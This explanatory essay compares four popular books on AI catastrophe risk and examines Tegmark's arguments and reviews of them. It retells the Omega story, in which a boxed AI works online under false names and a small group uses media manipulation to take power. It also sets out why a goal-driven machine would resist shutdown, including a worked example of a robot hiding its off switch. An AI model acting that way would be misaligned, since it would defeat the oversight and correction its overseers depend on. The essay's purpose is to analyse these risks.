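# Four popular AI books that argue the risk of catastrophe is real: Life 3.0, Human Compatible, The Coming Wave and Nexus

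## The four books, their authors and the risks they describe

Four books for general readers, published between 2017 and 2024, argue that artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, could bring catastrophe. In *Life 3.0* (August 2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that a machine far more capable than people would achieve whatever goals it had, so humanity's future would depend on whether those goals matched human ones. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell blames his own profession for building machines with a fixed objective, which a powerful enough machine will pursue past the point where people want it to stop. Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar, worries most that powerful tools in AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) will become so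 cheap that almost anyone can use them. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that societies will hand their decisions to a non-human intelligence that nobody fully understands.

The four books followed *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which did most to make the subject known. Bostrom argued that machines much cleverer than people could end human history unless their builders worked out beforehand how to control them. The book was demanding and in places odd. A Physics Today reviewer, in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, recalled that its passages on selecting embryos for greater intelligence had raised eyebrows. Frank Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, his Wall Street Journal review of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, wrote that many computer scientists still fiercely resisted Bostrom's idea, though he thought it had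 gained credence, partly thanks to Tegmark.

The technology changed a good deal between the first book and the last. *Life 3.0* came out the year after AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, a startling result from a program that could do nothing else. *Human Compatible* came out three years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so Russell had to ask his readers to imagine a machine they could talk to about anything. *The Coming Wave* appeared nine months after ChatGPT and *Nexus* a year after that, when readers could try such a machine. Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced in *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) an updated edition with a new afterword.

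### What each author could claim to know

Two of the four authors are scientists, but only Russell is a computer scientist. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook. He has taught a generation of students the method he describes, in which engineers specify a machine's objective. Because of that background, colleagues who had dismissed other people's warnings listened to his. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, praised Russell's book, calling himself a convert and setting Russell apart from "outside alarmists and futurists". Russell has less authority on how governments and companies will behave, and nobody has expert knowledge of superintelligent machines, since there have been none to study.

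Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became known for his work in cosmology. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and he became its president. Much of *Life 3.0* rests on the point that no law of nature limits intelligence to brains, which a physicist is well placed to argue. But he wrote as a well-informed outsider about how soon engineers might build a machine that outdoes the brain, and what it would be like.

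Suleyman left Oxford at 19, partway through a degree in philosophy and theology, and in 2010 he started DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman led the work of putting its research to practical use. He later co-founded another AI company, Inflection. In March 2024, six months after *The Coming Wave* came out, Microsoft made him chief executive of its new division, Microsoft AI. He still has that title, but GeekWire reported in *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure* that a reorganisation in March 2026 narrowed his role to building frontier models, the most capable systems a company can make, and leading Microsoft's work on superintelligence.

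Suleyman, who warns that nobody can contain the technology, now builds it for Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world. He knows at first hand what such companies can do and what drives them, which neither Harari nor Tegmark does. But he also has a commercial interest in the public believing that AI is immensely powerful and that people like him should handle it. He has not softened his public position since taking the job. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 1 December 2026) quotes him as telling the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Aligning a system means making it reliably pursue what people want.

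Harari took his doctorate in history at Oxford in 2002 and lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His earlier books, above all *Sapiens*, made him one of the best-known historians alive, and his publisher puts total sales at forty-five million copies. He can speak with authority about what happened when earlier societies changed how they kept and spread information. He relies on other people's work for what computers do, as any historian would, so his technical examples need more careful checking than his historical ones.

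### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AlphaGo was far from this. Superintelligence means a machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject usually argue that AGI could lead to superintelligence because a machine as good as people at designing AI could help design a better one, which could help design a better one still. People disagree about whether this process would take months or decades, or stall.

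Neither term implies that the machine is conscious or has feelings. Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", as quoted in the writer Derek Sivers's notes on *Life 3.0*. On this definition a chess program has a little intelligence and a person has a lot, whether or not either enjoys the game. The goals don't have to be good ones either, so a machine could be excellent at reaching a goal that no sane person would have set.

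That possibility is called goal misalignment: a machine competently pursues an objective that differs from what people want. For example, a navigation app asked for the quickest route can send several hundred drivers down a narrow street past a primary school just as the children come out. The app is doing what its makers designed it to do, which is to minimize travel time without accounting for the children. The problem stays small because a driver can look out of the window and turn round. Tegmark and Russell ask what would happen with a machine that controlled much more than a route, understood its situation better than the people in charge of it, and had an objective that gave it a reason to stop them from changing course.

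The four authors also worry about harms of different sizes. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the whole world, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A man-made virus that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could recover. If machines permanently took over every important decision, that would be existential even if everyone lived comfortably. Tegmark and Russell write mainly about existential risk. Suleyman mostly fears catastrophes in the broader sense, such as engineered diseases, automated weapons and states that can no longer govern. Harari covers both, from the collapse of democracies to the complete loss of human control.

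### A serious risk and a likely catastrophe

Calling a risk serious is a weaker claim than calling a catastrophe likely. If an airline lost one flight in every hundred, regulators would ground it the same day, even though almost every passenger who boarded that morning would have landed safely. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash is far from likely, but it is serious because a crash is so bad and nobody needs to accept the risk.

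The distinction determines what counts as a good objection. A critic who argues that AI will probably turn out fine has answered an author who predicts disaster, but not one who only calls the risk serious. To answer the second author, the critic has to show that the chance of disaster is negligible, for instance because superintelligence is impossible or because engineers will easily notice and correct a machine with the wrong goals. But almost anything could end badly, so an author who makes the weaker claim needs to give a believable account of how the harm would happen and some reason to think it is more than a remote possibility. The weaker claim also leaves open how much people should give up to avoid the danger, so a reader may agree with all four authors that the risk is serious and still disagree with them about what to do.

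Tegmark makes the weaker claim. He describes a dozen futures, some of them delightful, and asks readers which they would prefer. Harari reviewed *Life 3.0* for the Guardian in 2017, in a piece Gulf News also ran as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, and observed that Tegmark was not pushing any one prediction. The Physics Today reviewer thought Tegmark dwells mostly on ways a superintelligence could be horrible to people. Both can be right, since Tegmark can describe many ways AI could go wrong without estimating how likely they are.

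Russell argues that if engineers go on building machines around fixed objectives, and if those machines come to exceed human intelligence, people should expect to lose control of them. That is a strong claim, but it is conditional, and he does not say that both conditions will be met. He also spends a large part of the book on a different way to build machines, which would be pointless if he thought disaster was probable whatever anyone did. *Human Compatible*, too, therefore argues that the risk is serious, and it proposes a remedy.

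In The Coming Wave, Suleyman comes closest to predicting catastrophe, though he stops short of it. He thinks that useful technologies nearly always spread, that AI and synthetic biology will too, and that some people will use them to do enormous harm. He uses "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology. His reasoning makes containment seem impossible, but he insists that it must be made possible and ends with a programme of measures. He also expects the same technologies to make the coming decade the most productive in history.

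The publisher's summary of Nexus describes a network that "threatens to annihilate us". Harari's own claim is weaker, because it depends on choices that societies still have to make, above all whether they keep institutions that can find and admit their own mistakes.

### Four authors who knew one another

The four books, by a physicist, a computer scientist, an entrepreneur and a historian, all argue that the risk of AI catastrophe is real. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the four writers did not reach their conclusions very independently.

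Tegmark and Russell had been allies for years. In 2014 they wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the Independent newspaper with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel prize winner. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Five years later Russell's publisher used nearly the same sentence to promote *Human Compatible*. The University of Cambridge (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, described Russell as a board member of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute who held one of its research grants.

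They then wrote about each other's books. Russell reviewed *Life 3.0* in the journal Nature and admitted that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise. Tegmark called *Human Compatible* a must-read and its solution "concrete and promising". The website of *The Coming Wave* carries praise from both Russell and Harari, and a year later Suleyman called Harari's *Nexus* "masterful and provocative". The Economist filmed a conversation between Harari and Suleyman in September 2023, and Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published another, *On the Eve of Abundance*, in November 2026.

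The connections between the books extend to their cover endorsements. Bostrom and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson both praised *Life 3.0*, and Brynjolfsson said that the next decade could be humanity's best or its worst. Six years later he praised *The Coming Wave* by making the same point in almost the same words.

Agreement among four authors is stronger evidence if each reached the view independently. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a one in five chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a well-informed author is twice as likely to call the risk serious if it is than if it is not. Each author who reaches that view independently then doubles the odds, so four authors raise them to 16 to 4, and the reader should be 80 per cent confident. If all four took the view from a single source, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only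 to 2 to 4, or about 33 per cent.

The real figure lies somewhere between those two. Tegmark and Russell nearly count as one source, since they share an argument and an institute. Suleyman and Harari are more independent. Praise on a book's website is poor evidence of where its ideas came from, because publishers ask for it and authors return the favour. Harari also criticised Tegmark in his 2017 review for neglecting biotechnology, which he later praised Suleyman for covering. Russell commended *The Coming Wave* as a guide to keeping power over "entities far more powerful than ourselves", which describes Russell's own problem fairly but Suleyman's only partly.

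Another reason for caution is that these four books were chosen because they argue the risk is real, so their agreement on that point is guaranteed. This would be true even if the four writers had never met. Plenty of people who know the field at least as well as Suleyman or Harari looked at the same technology and were not alarmed, and a reader who wanted to count opinions on each side would have to include theirs.

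## Tegmark's Life 3.0 and the danger of competent machines with the wrong goals

Max Tegmark begins his argument with the bacteria of four billion years ago. He wants a definition of life that covers intelligent machines as well as people, so he defines it broadly, as a process that can keep its complexity and copy itself. He then sorts living things into three stages by how much of themselves they can redesign. In his terms, borrowed from computing, a creature's hardware is its body, and its software is everything it uses to decide what to do, including abilities such as recognising a friend or speaking French.

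Life 1.0 can redesign neither its hardware nor its software. Many bacteria have a sensor for sugar, and they reverse the spin of their flagella, the tiny propellers that move them, when the sugar level around them drops. This rule is encoded in their DNA rather than learned, and only evolution can change it, over many generations.

Life 2.0, which means people, can redesign much of its software but very little of its hardware. Tegmark estimates that a person's DNA holds about a gigabyte of information and the connections in an adult brain about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much, so adults must have learned nearly everything they know after birth. Learning is also much faster than evolution. Bacteria may need many generations to become resistant to an antibiotic, but a girl who learns she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

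Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could redesign both its hardware and its software. Tegmark admits that the borders between the stages are fuzzy, and suggests a mouse might count as 1.1 and a person with a pacemaker as 2.1. The step to 3.0 matters to his argument about danger because the brain limits how much a person can learn, while a machine that could design its own hardware would be limited only by the laws of physics.

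Tegmark also uses physics to argue that such a machine is possible. Any object that can rest in several stable states can store information, so a ball lying in one of sixteen valleys records as much as four on-off switches. When someone emails a document to a printer, the same information passes through magnetised spots on a disk, radio waves and pulses of laser light before it becomes ink. Computation doesn't depend on a particular material either. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of one simple kind of switch, and Alan Turing proved that a computer able to do a certain bare minimum can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. So if thinking is a kind of computation, it doesn't need a brain.

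The argument depends heavily on that "if", though most AI researchers would grant it. It also gives no date. When the organisers of a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of matching people, the median answer was 2055, and some guessed hundreds of years. Tegmark thought this uncertainty was reason enough to start work on safety, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

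### Why malice and consciousness drop out

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which deliberately leaves out feelings and good intentions. He also doesn't measure it on a single scale like IQ, because a program that plays only chess and one that plays only Go are good at different things. He says something has a goal if the easiest way to explain its behaviour is by the effect it brings about. A heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target in this sense, and it is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not machines can really want anything.

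Under these definitions, a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. Tegmark gives consciousness its own chapter because he thinks it matters a great deal to which futures are worth having, but his argument that machines could do harm doesn't rely on that chapter.

Tegmark argues that a machine would not need malice to be dangerous either. His example is an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric dam who finds an anthill in the valley that the project will flood. The engineer has nothing against ants, but they are in the way of his goal and he is much more capable than they are. Tegmark wants people to avoid ending up in the ants' position. The machine also would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to do things for it without telling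 them why.

Rose recounts that in 2014 Tegmark was impressed by a DeepMind program he watched learn the arcade game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a bouncing ball. The program played badly at first, but it soon found a highly effective technique that nobody at DeepMind had thought of. The same program learned 49 games and beat its human testers at more than half. Nothing went wrong, but DeepMind had chosen the goal without foreseeing how the program would achieve it.

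Tegmark argues too quickly that a superintelligence would prevail over people. He writes that it is by definition much better at achieving its goals than people are at achieving theirs, and "will therefore prevail". He invites doubters to try beating a good chess program. But a child can beat the best chess program by closing the laptop. A machine's skill lets it prevail only if it has the opportunity to use that skill, so Tegmark needs to explain how it would get that opportunity. He offers a story about this and, much later in the book, an argument.

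### The tale of the Omega team

Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0* with a story, a slightly shortened version of which appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. A group called the Omega Team has built an AI named Prometheus inside a large company. Most of the staff see the team as dreamers who are decades away from AGI, and the team hides how close it is. Prometheus is worse than people at many things, but the team has concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems. The team is following a 1965 idea from the mathematician Irving Good that a machine that can design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion".

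The Omegas start Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at developing AI but vastly faster, and by ten it has produced an improved version of itself. The fifth version, which arrives at two in the afternoon, astonishes them. By nightfall they have the tenth and decide to make money with it.

The team first earns money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for jobs such as transcribing recordings or describing pictures. Prometheus can do about half of the kinds of job there. The team rents computers from Amazon's cloud, runs Prometheus's programs on them under thousands of false names, and earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends. It doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about a million dollars a day, the most it can take without attracting attention.

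Computer games are the obvious next product, but the team's security specialist objects. The Omegas don't know how Prometheus's goals may change as it rewrites itself, so they keep it on machines with no internet connection and run its programs inside a sealed software "box", whose memory they wipe after each job. A game would have to run on the customer's computer, outside the box. They make animated films instead, because Prometheus can't escape through a film. Within three months their streaming service is taking in over $100 million a day. They then use shell companies to send Prometheus's research reports to scientists who believe colleagues at another site wrote them, and a worldwide boom in batteries, solar panels and medicines follows.

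The Omegas turn to politics last. They launch free news channels that lose money on purpose and earn the public's trust with excellent reporting. After about two years, they begin using the channels to shape opinion, calming old conflicts and building support for a programme of tax cuts, free trade, open borders and smaller armies, which weakens every government. Parties with that programme win election after election, and a charity that the Omegas control ends up as a world government in all but name. Tegmark ends the story there, without saying what the Omegas mean to do with the world.

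Prometheus obeys its makers throughout the prelude. The Omegas, a handful of idealists in a company, seize power, and almost nobody else knows. The prelude is therefore an odd illustration of machines with the wrong goals, and it better illustrates the danger of too much power in too few human hands. Tegmark turns to machines with the wrong goals in a later chapter, where he argues that if the Omegas had failed to control Prometheus, it might have taken over the world even faster than they did.

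### The story and the evidence of 2026

Two steps in the tale were guesses in 2017 but can now be measured. One is that AI would speed up the development of better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. From the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, those with a clear test of success, about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

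So the mechanism in the story is real, at least in one company, but it is much slower. At twice the old pace, two years of progress take one year, whereas Prometheus went through nine redesigns in a single day. Tegmark also considered an explosion over years or decades, which looks more like the present pace. He thought it would probably leave many competing powers instead of a single ruler. Outsiders have limited means of checking the pace, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

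The other step is an AI making money by working online. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure something close to this. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and count how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In the results that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, that model scored 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

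The share rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The freelance projects are also harder than most of what Prometheus did on its first weekend, since they take much more skill than transcribing a recording. In this kind of work, real AI has roughly caught up with the fictional Prometheus.

The Omegas' monopoly has not come true. They could keep two dollars for every one they spent because nobody else had such a machine. Several companies now sell agents that do paid work, and competition among them passes much of the gain to customers. In the rest of the plot, one team quietly buys the world's media and then its governments. This depends on a lead that no company has had so far, and on tax inspectors, rivals and intelligence agencies failing to notice for several years.

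### How almost any goal produces the same subgoals

Tegmark's argument for why a machine might work against its makers comes much later, in his chapter on goals. He credits it to Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher who set it out in a 2008 essay, and to Nick Bostrom, who developed it. Nobody can predict what final goal a superintelligence would have, but some of the steps toward any goal are the same. Better hardware, better software and a more accurate picture of the world will help a machine achieve whatever goal it has. It therefore has reason to acquire resources, which better hardware requires, and to avoid being destroyed. It also has reason to keep its goal unchanged, since a later version with another goal would stop working toward this one. Tegmark asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew that it would make you want to kill the people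 you love.

Tegmark's example is a robot in a simple game, whose only goal is to bring sheep from a pasture to a barn before a wolf eats them. The robot has a reason to protect itself, because it can't save any more sheep if it runs into the bomb on the path. It has a reason to explore, because it could find a shorter way to the barn. It also has a reason to collect things, because a potion would make it run faster and a gun would let it shoot the wolf. Nobody programmed the robot to preserve itself, explore or acquire things, but all three follow from its goal of saving sheep.

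Tegmark argues that a superintelligence whose only goal was to play Go as well as possible would rationally turn the solar system into a giant computer, without regard for anyone living there. Even a kind goal might not make a machine safe. A machine told only to minimise harm to humanity would resist being switched off, because it would expect people to hurt one another more without it.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it needs premises that Tegmark does not always spell out. One is that the machine can plan. His heat-seeking missile has a goal in a minimal sense, but it never gathers resources or protects itself, and it destroys itself on arrival. Subgoals such as self-protection appear only in a machine that can foresee the results of different plans, including plans in which someone turns it off, and choose between them. Tegmark's definition shows that machines can have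 goals without consciousness, but not that every machine with a goal will plan.

The argument also assumes that the machine has a long-term goal. Suppose that the robot saves ten sheep a day and that its owner intends to switch it off this evening. If its score counts sheep over the next hundred days, accepting the shutdown gives it 10. If it spends today hiding the switch, with an even chance of success, it saves nothing today but has a one in two chance of saving 990 sheep over the other 99 days. That is worth 495 on average, so hiding the switch is much better. If its score counts only today's sheep, it loses ten sheep by hiding the switch and gains nothing. Tegmark's wording is consistent with this, since he warns against a single open-ended goal "with no constraints". The danger he describes therefore applies only to some designs, and how worried to be depends on whether companies will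 build machines with long-term, open-ended goals. They have a commercial reason to, because a machine that can run a project for months is worth more than one that stops every evening.

The machine must also be strong enough for resistance to help it achieve its goal. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding its off switch would do better to keep looking after the sheep. So a weak machine may cause no trouble, but its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a stronger machine with the same goal would behave.

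Finally, the machine's goal has to differ from what people want. Tegmark says that preventing this means getting the machine to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them. Learning them is hard because people leave so much unsaid. Tegmark writes that if you ask a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, one that takes the request literally will get you there "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Adopting them is hard because the makers can change a machine freely while it is too simple to understand human goals, but once it understands them it may be powerful enough to stop them. A child spends years between those two stages, but Tegmark thought that a machine improving itself quickly might pass from one to the other in days or hours.

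Tegmark is least sure that a machine would keep the goals it was given. Earlier writers had reasoned that a friendly machine would stay friendly for ever because it would protect its own goals. Tegmark points out that a machine also has reason to improve its understanding of the world, which may lead it to abandon those goals. Evolution built people to copy their genes, but once people understood this, they found the purpose dull and invented contraception. A machine might outgrow its makers' goal in the same way. This weakens the case that a machine would pursue a bad goal without end, but it also removes the guarantee that it would keep a good one.

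### Twelve futures

Tegmark wanted people to think in advance about what should happen if they built a superintelligence, so he describes twelve outcomes over the next ten thousand years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary on the website of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, lists them in the same words as the book. The outcomes fall into four groups.

| Group | Scenario | What happens |
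|---|---|---|
| Humans in control of a superintelligence | Enslaved god | People confine the machine and use the technology and wealth it produces, for good or ill |
| AI in control, humans alive | Benevolent dictator | The machine runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector god | The machine makes people happier in secret, and many doubt that it exists |
| | Libertarian utopia | Humans, human-machine hybrids, minds copied into computers and superintelligences live together under property rights |
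| | Gatekeeper | The machine interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence |
| | Zookeeper | The machine keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals |
| Humans gone | Conquerors | The machine decides that people are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them |
| | Descendants | Machines replace people gently, and the last people regard them as their children |
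| AI never built | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, hybrids and copied minds live together with no private property and a guaranteed income |
| | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research for good |
| | Reversion | Humanity returns to a simple farming life like that of the Amish |
| | Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself off by other means first |

Humans control a superintelligence in only one of the twelve futures. AI is in control even in the libertarian utopia, because the machines there are so much richer and cleverer than people that nobody could challenge them. Tegmark doubts that this utopia would last. He asks why the machines would keep respecting the property of people they have no use for, and notes that they could persuade those people to sell.

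The benevolent dictator is the most detailed of the pleasant futures. A machine divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, games or parties, and people move between them as they like. There is no poverty or disease, but everyone wears a bracelet through which the machine can watch, sedate or execute them. Tegmark's comparison of the two futures without people is also uncomfortable. He observes that they are nearly the same over billions of years, and that the only real difference is how the last few generations of people feel about it.

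A future without superintelligence could still be dangerous. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a surveillance state exists to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and he thinks ordinary machine learning would be enough to run it. He quotes a former lieutenant colonel of the Stasi, the East German secret police, who could tap only forty telephones at a time and said that modern methods would have been "a dream come true". Humanity could also destroy itself. Tegmark thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably above one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of going ten thousand years without one is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000.

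Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported that 14,866 people had answered an online questionnaire tied to the book. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it came, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The respondents chose to take part, and many presumably found the survey through the book or the institute, so their answers can't be taken to represent the public's.

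Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) provided a better guide to public opinion, a national survey of 2,000 American adults. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, like that for medicines. Most did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the questions, so the exact figures should be treated with some care.

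### What reviewers made of it

Scientists mostly liked the book. In his Nature review, Stuart Russell accepted its premise and called the thought that present decisions might settle whether life spreads through the universe "both seductive and overwhelming". The computer scientist Haym Hirsh, in Science, found the book highly readable. He recommended it as a companion to two books that go into more detail, *The Second Machine Age*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, on the near-term economy, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on the route to superhuman machines.

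The science journalist Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, thought the book more grounded than Tegmark's earlier one on multiple universes. He also discussed its section on automated judges, which most reviewers passed over. These judges might be faster and fairer than tired human ones, but they can pick up prejudice from their training data, and Tegmark asks whether a defendant deserves a better explanation than that the system was trained on lots of data. The problem doesn't require superintelligence and was already real in 2017. A year earlier, a study had found bias against African-Americans in software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

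The Kirkus Reviews critic called *Life 3.0* "expert but often wildly speculative" and remarked that prophecies have a dreadful record. The Omega story's account of machines doing paid work has held up well, but its timetable and world government remain speculation. The same critic thought Tegmark's remedies for mass unemployment were a stretch, and they have not yet been tested.

Rose complained instead that Tegmark neither defended nor refuted most of his futures, which made the exercise seem "divorced from reality". Rose also called his wish that people should decide what they want to happen "quite noble, if a tad naive", and lost patience after finding that the website for the debate was full of advertising for the book. Tegmark does give reasons why some of the futures, such as the libertarian utopia, might never happen. The charge of naivety is stronger, because in his own Omega story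 a small group decides everyone's future without asking, and he writes much more about what people might choose than about how their choice would bind a company in a race.

Publishers Weekly's reviewer noted that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling such machines would be almost impossible. In his chapter on goals, Tegmark argues that controlling a superintelligence once it is built may be close to hopeless, but giving it the right goals beforehand need not be. He wants the research to start early because he thinks it may take decades. His position is consistent, but it leaves out the case in which the research fails. The alternative is not to build the machine, but in 2017 Tegmark thought that only a global totalitarian state could make the world give up a powerful technology, because any country that refused to give it up would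 grow rich and strong enough to take over. Three-quarters of Americans want AI regulated like medicines, but this does not refute him, since the difficulty is getting rival countries to do the same.

Leonardo Impett wrote the most hostile of the reviews, for the New Left Review. He found more in the book about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and still less about their place in global capitalism. He also objected to the division of life into hardware and software, arguing that Tegmark simply assumed brains separate the two as completely as computers do. Impett has a point, because learning physically changes the connections between brain cells. His objection weakens the three stages as an account of biology, but it has little effect on Tegmark's warning, which requires only a machine that can improve itself, and machines do separate hardware from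 software.

Impett's other technical objection was that Tegmark had conflated two claims. Turing's proof shows that any computer can do what any other can, but not that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Impett wrote that many researchers would doubt it could, which was reasonable in 2017. But the models that now match professionals on two freelance projects in five learned mostly from text and images, without a body, so Tegmark was nearer the truth on this question. Impett's complaint about capitalism has held up better. Tegmark put his AI in the hands of idealists who wanted to save the world, and wrote little about what firms would do with such machines to please their shareholders.

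In his Guardian review, Harari agreed with Tegmark that competence was the problem and that evil robots were a distraction. But he thought Tegmark had looked for the danger too far ahead. He expected the merger of AI with biotechnology to decide the course of the century, because computing power would make it possible to "hack" human beings by predicting their feelings, choosing for them and manipulating what they want. Fairly crude AI could do this long before any superintelligence existed. Once an algorithm knew people better than they knew themselves, elections and free markets would lose their point and authority would pass to the algorithm. He expected "apocalypse by shopping" rather than killer machines.

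Tegmark did not miss this entirely. His surveillance state runs on machine learning well short of human level, and the Omegas win elections by knowing exactly what will move each audience. He treats biotechnology mainly as a source of deadly germs, so Harari was right that the merger is missing. But Harari offered no evidence in the review that algorithms could read people so well, and his prediction that elections would become obsolete is about as bold as anything in Tegmark's book.

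Harari's last criticism was about scale. He argued that AI makes old puzzles about consciousness and free will urgent, because engineers designing a self-driving car can't wait for philosophers to agree, and investors are even less patient. Tegmark was probably right to follow such questions out to the galaxy and across billions of years, but most readers would not go with him. Political systems can barely plan for decades, and voters were thinking about Donald Trump and Brexit. Harari expected politicians chasing votes, shareholders watching quarterly revenue and marketing experts to make the important decisions.

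Tegmark also wrote that most voters seemed to have no opinion about AI. That was fair in 2017, but the institute's 2025 survey suggests it no longer is. The respondents cared about safety rules, though, and the survey's headline findings don't concern the fate of the galaxy. Tegmark's argument doesn't need his cosmic chapter. The chapter raises the stakes, but a machine that treated people as the engineer treats the ants would be a catastrophe even on one planet and within one lifetime.

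## Russell's Human Compatible and the case against machines with fixed goals

Max Tegmark warned about machines with an open-ended goal that differs from what people want, but he could not say whether anyone would build one. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that his own profession routinely builds machines of roughly this kind because its basic method requires it.

Russell came to this view slowly. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought this might be the most important question facing humanity. That November, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives for ever, people travel faster than light, aliens arrive, or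 people invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last, because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve some of the other things on the list. In a later talk he joked about how calmly people were taking the prospect, describing an alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years and gets an out-of-office reply.

### The standard model

Russell calls people intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, given what they have perceived. Winning the lottery doesn't show intelligence, because buying a ticket was unlikely to achieve the objective. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, but machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them. Engineers write down an objective and build a machine that pursues it as well as possible. Russell calls this the standard model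 of AI.

Other fields work the same way. An engineer designing an autopilot chooses a quantity for it to keep as low as possible, such as the distance from the planned course. Statisticians choose a measure of error for a program to minimise. Russell writes that the method worked well while machines were stupid and could affect little, because anyone who had chosen the wrong objective could switch the machine off, fix the problem and try again.

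Russell objects to the standard model's measure of success, under which a better machine is one that better achieves whatever objective it has. Progress in AI therefore makes a bad objective more harmful. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw this in 1960, after watching a program by Arthur Samuel learn to play draughts far better than Samuel could. Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

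Russell thinks people can't be sure, because they can't write down everything they care about. He uses the same example as Tegmark, a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, and then tries to fix the instruction by adding rules. If the car is also told to obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. It may even push other cars out of the way. Each new rule fixes one problem and exposes another, until there are enough rules for the car to drive roughly as a good driver would. This works for cars because their mistakes are local and engineers can find most of them in simulators and on millions of miles of test drives, but nobody can run such tests on a machine that acts on the whole planet.

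The same problem occurs in nature. Animals seek what feels rewarding, which mostly helps them survive and breed. But the pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives on an island off Panama, appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats, and Russell reports that it may be dying out.

### Gorillas, Midas and the missing oxygen

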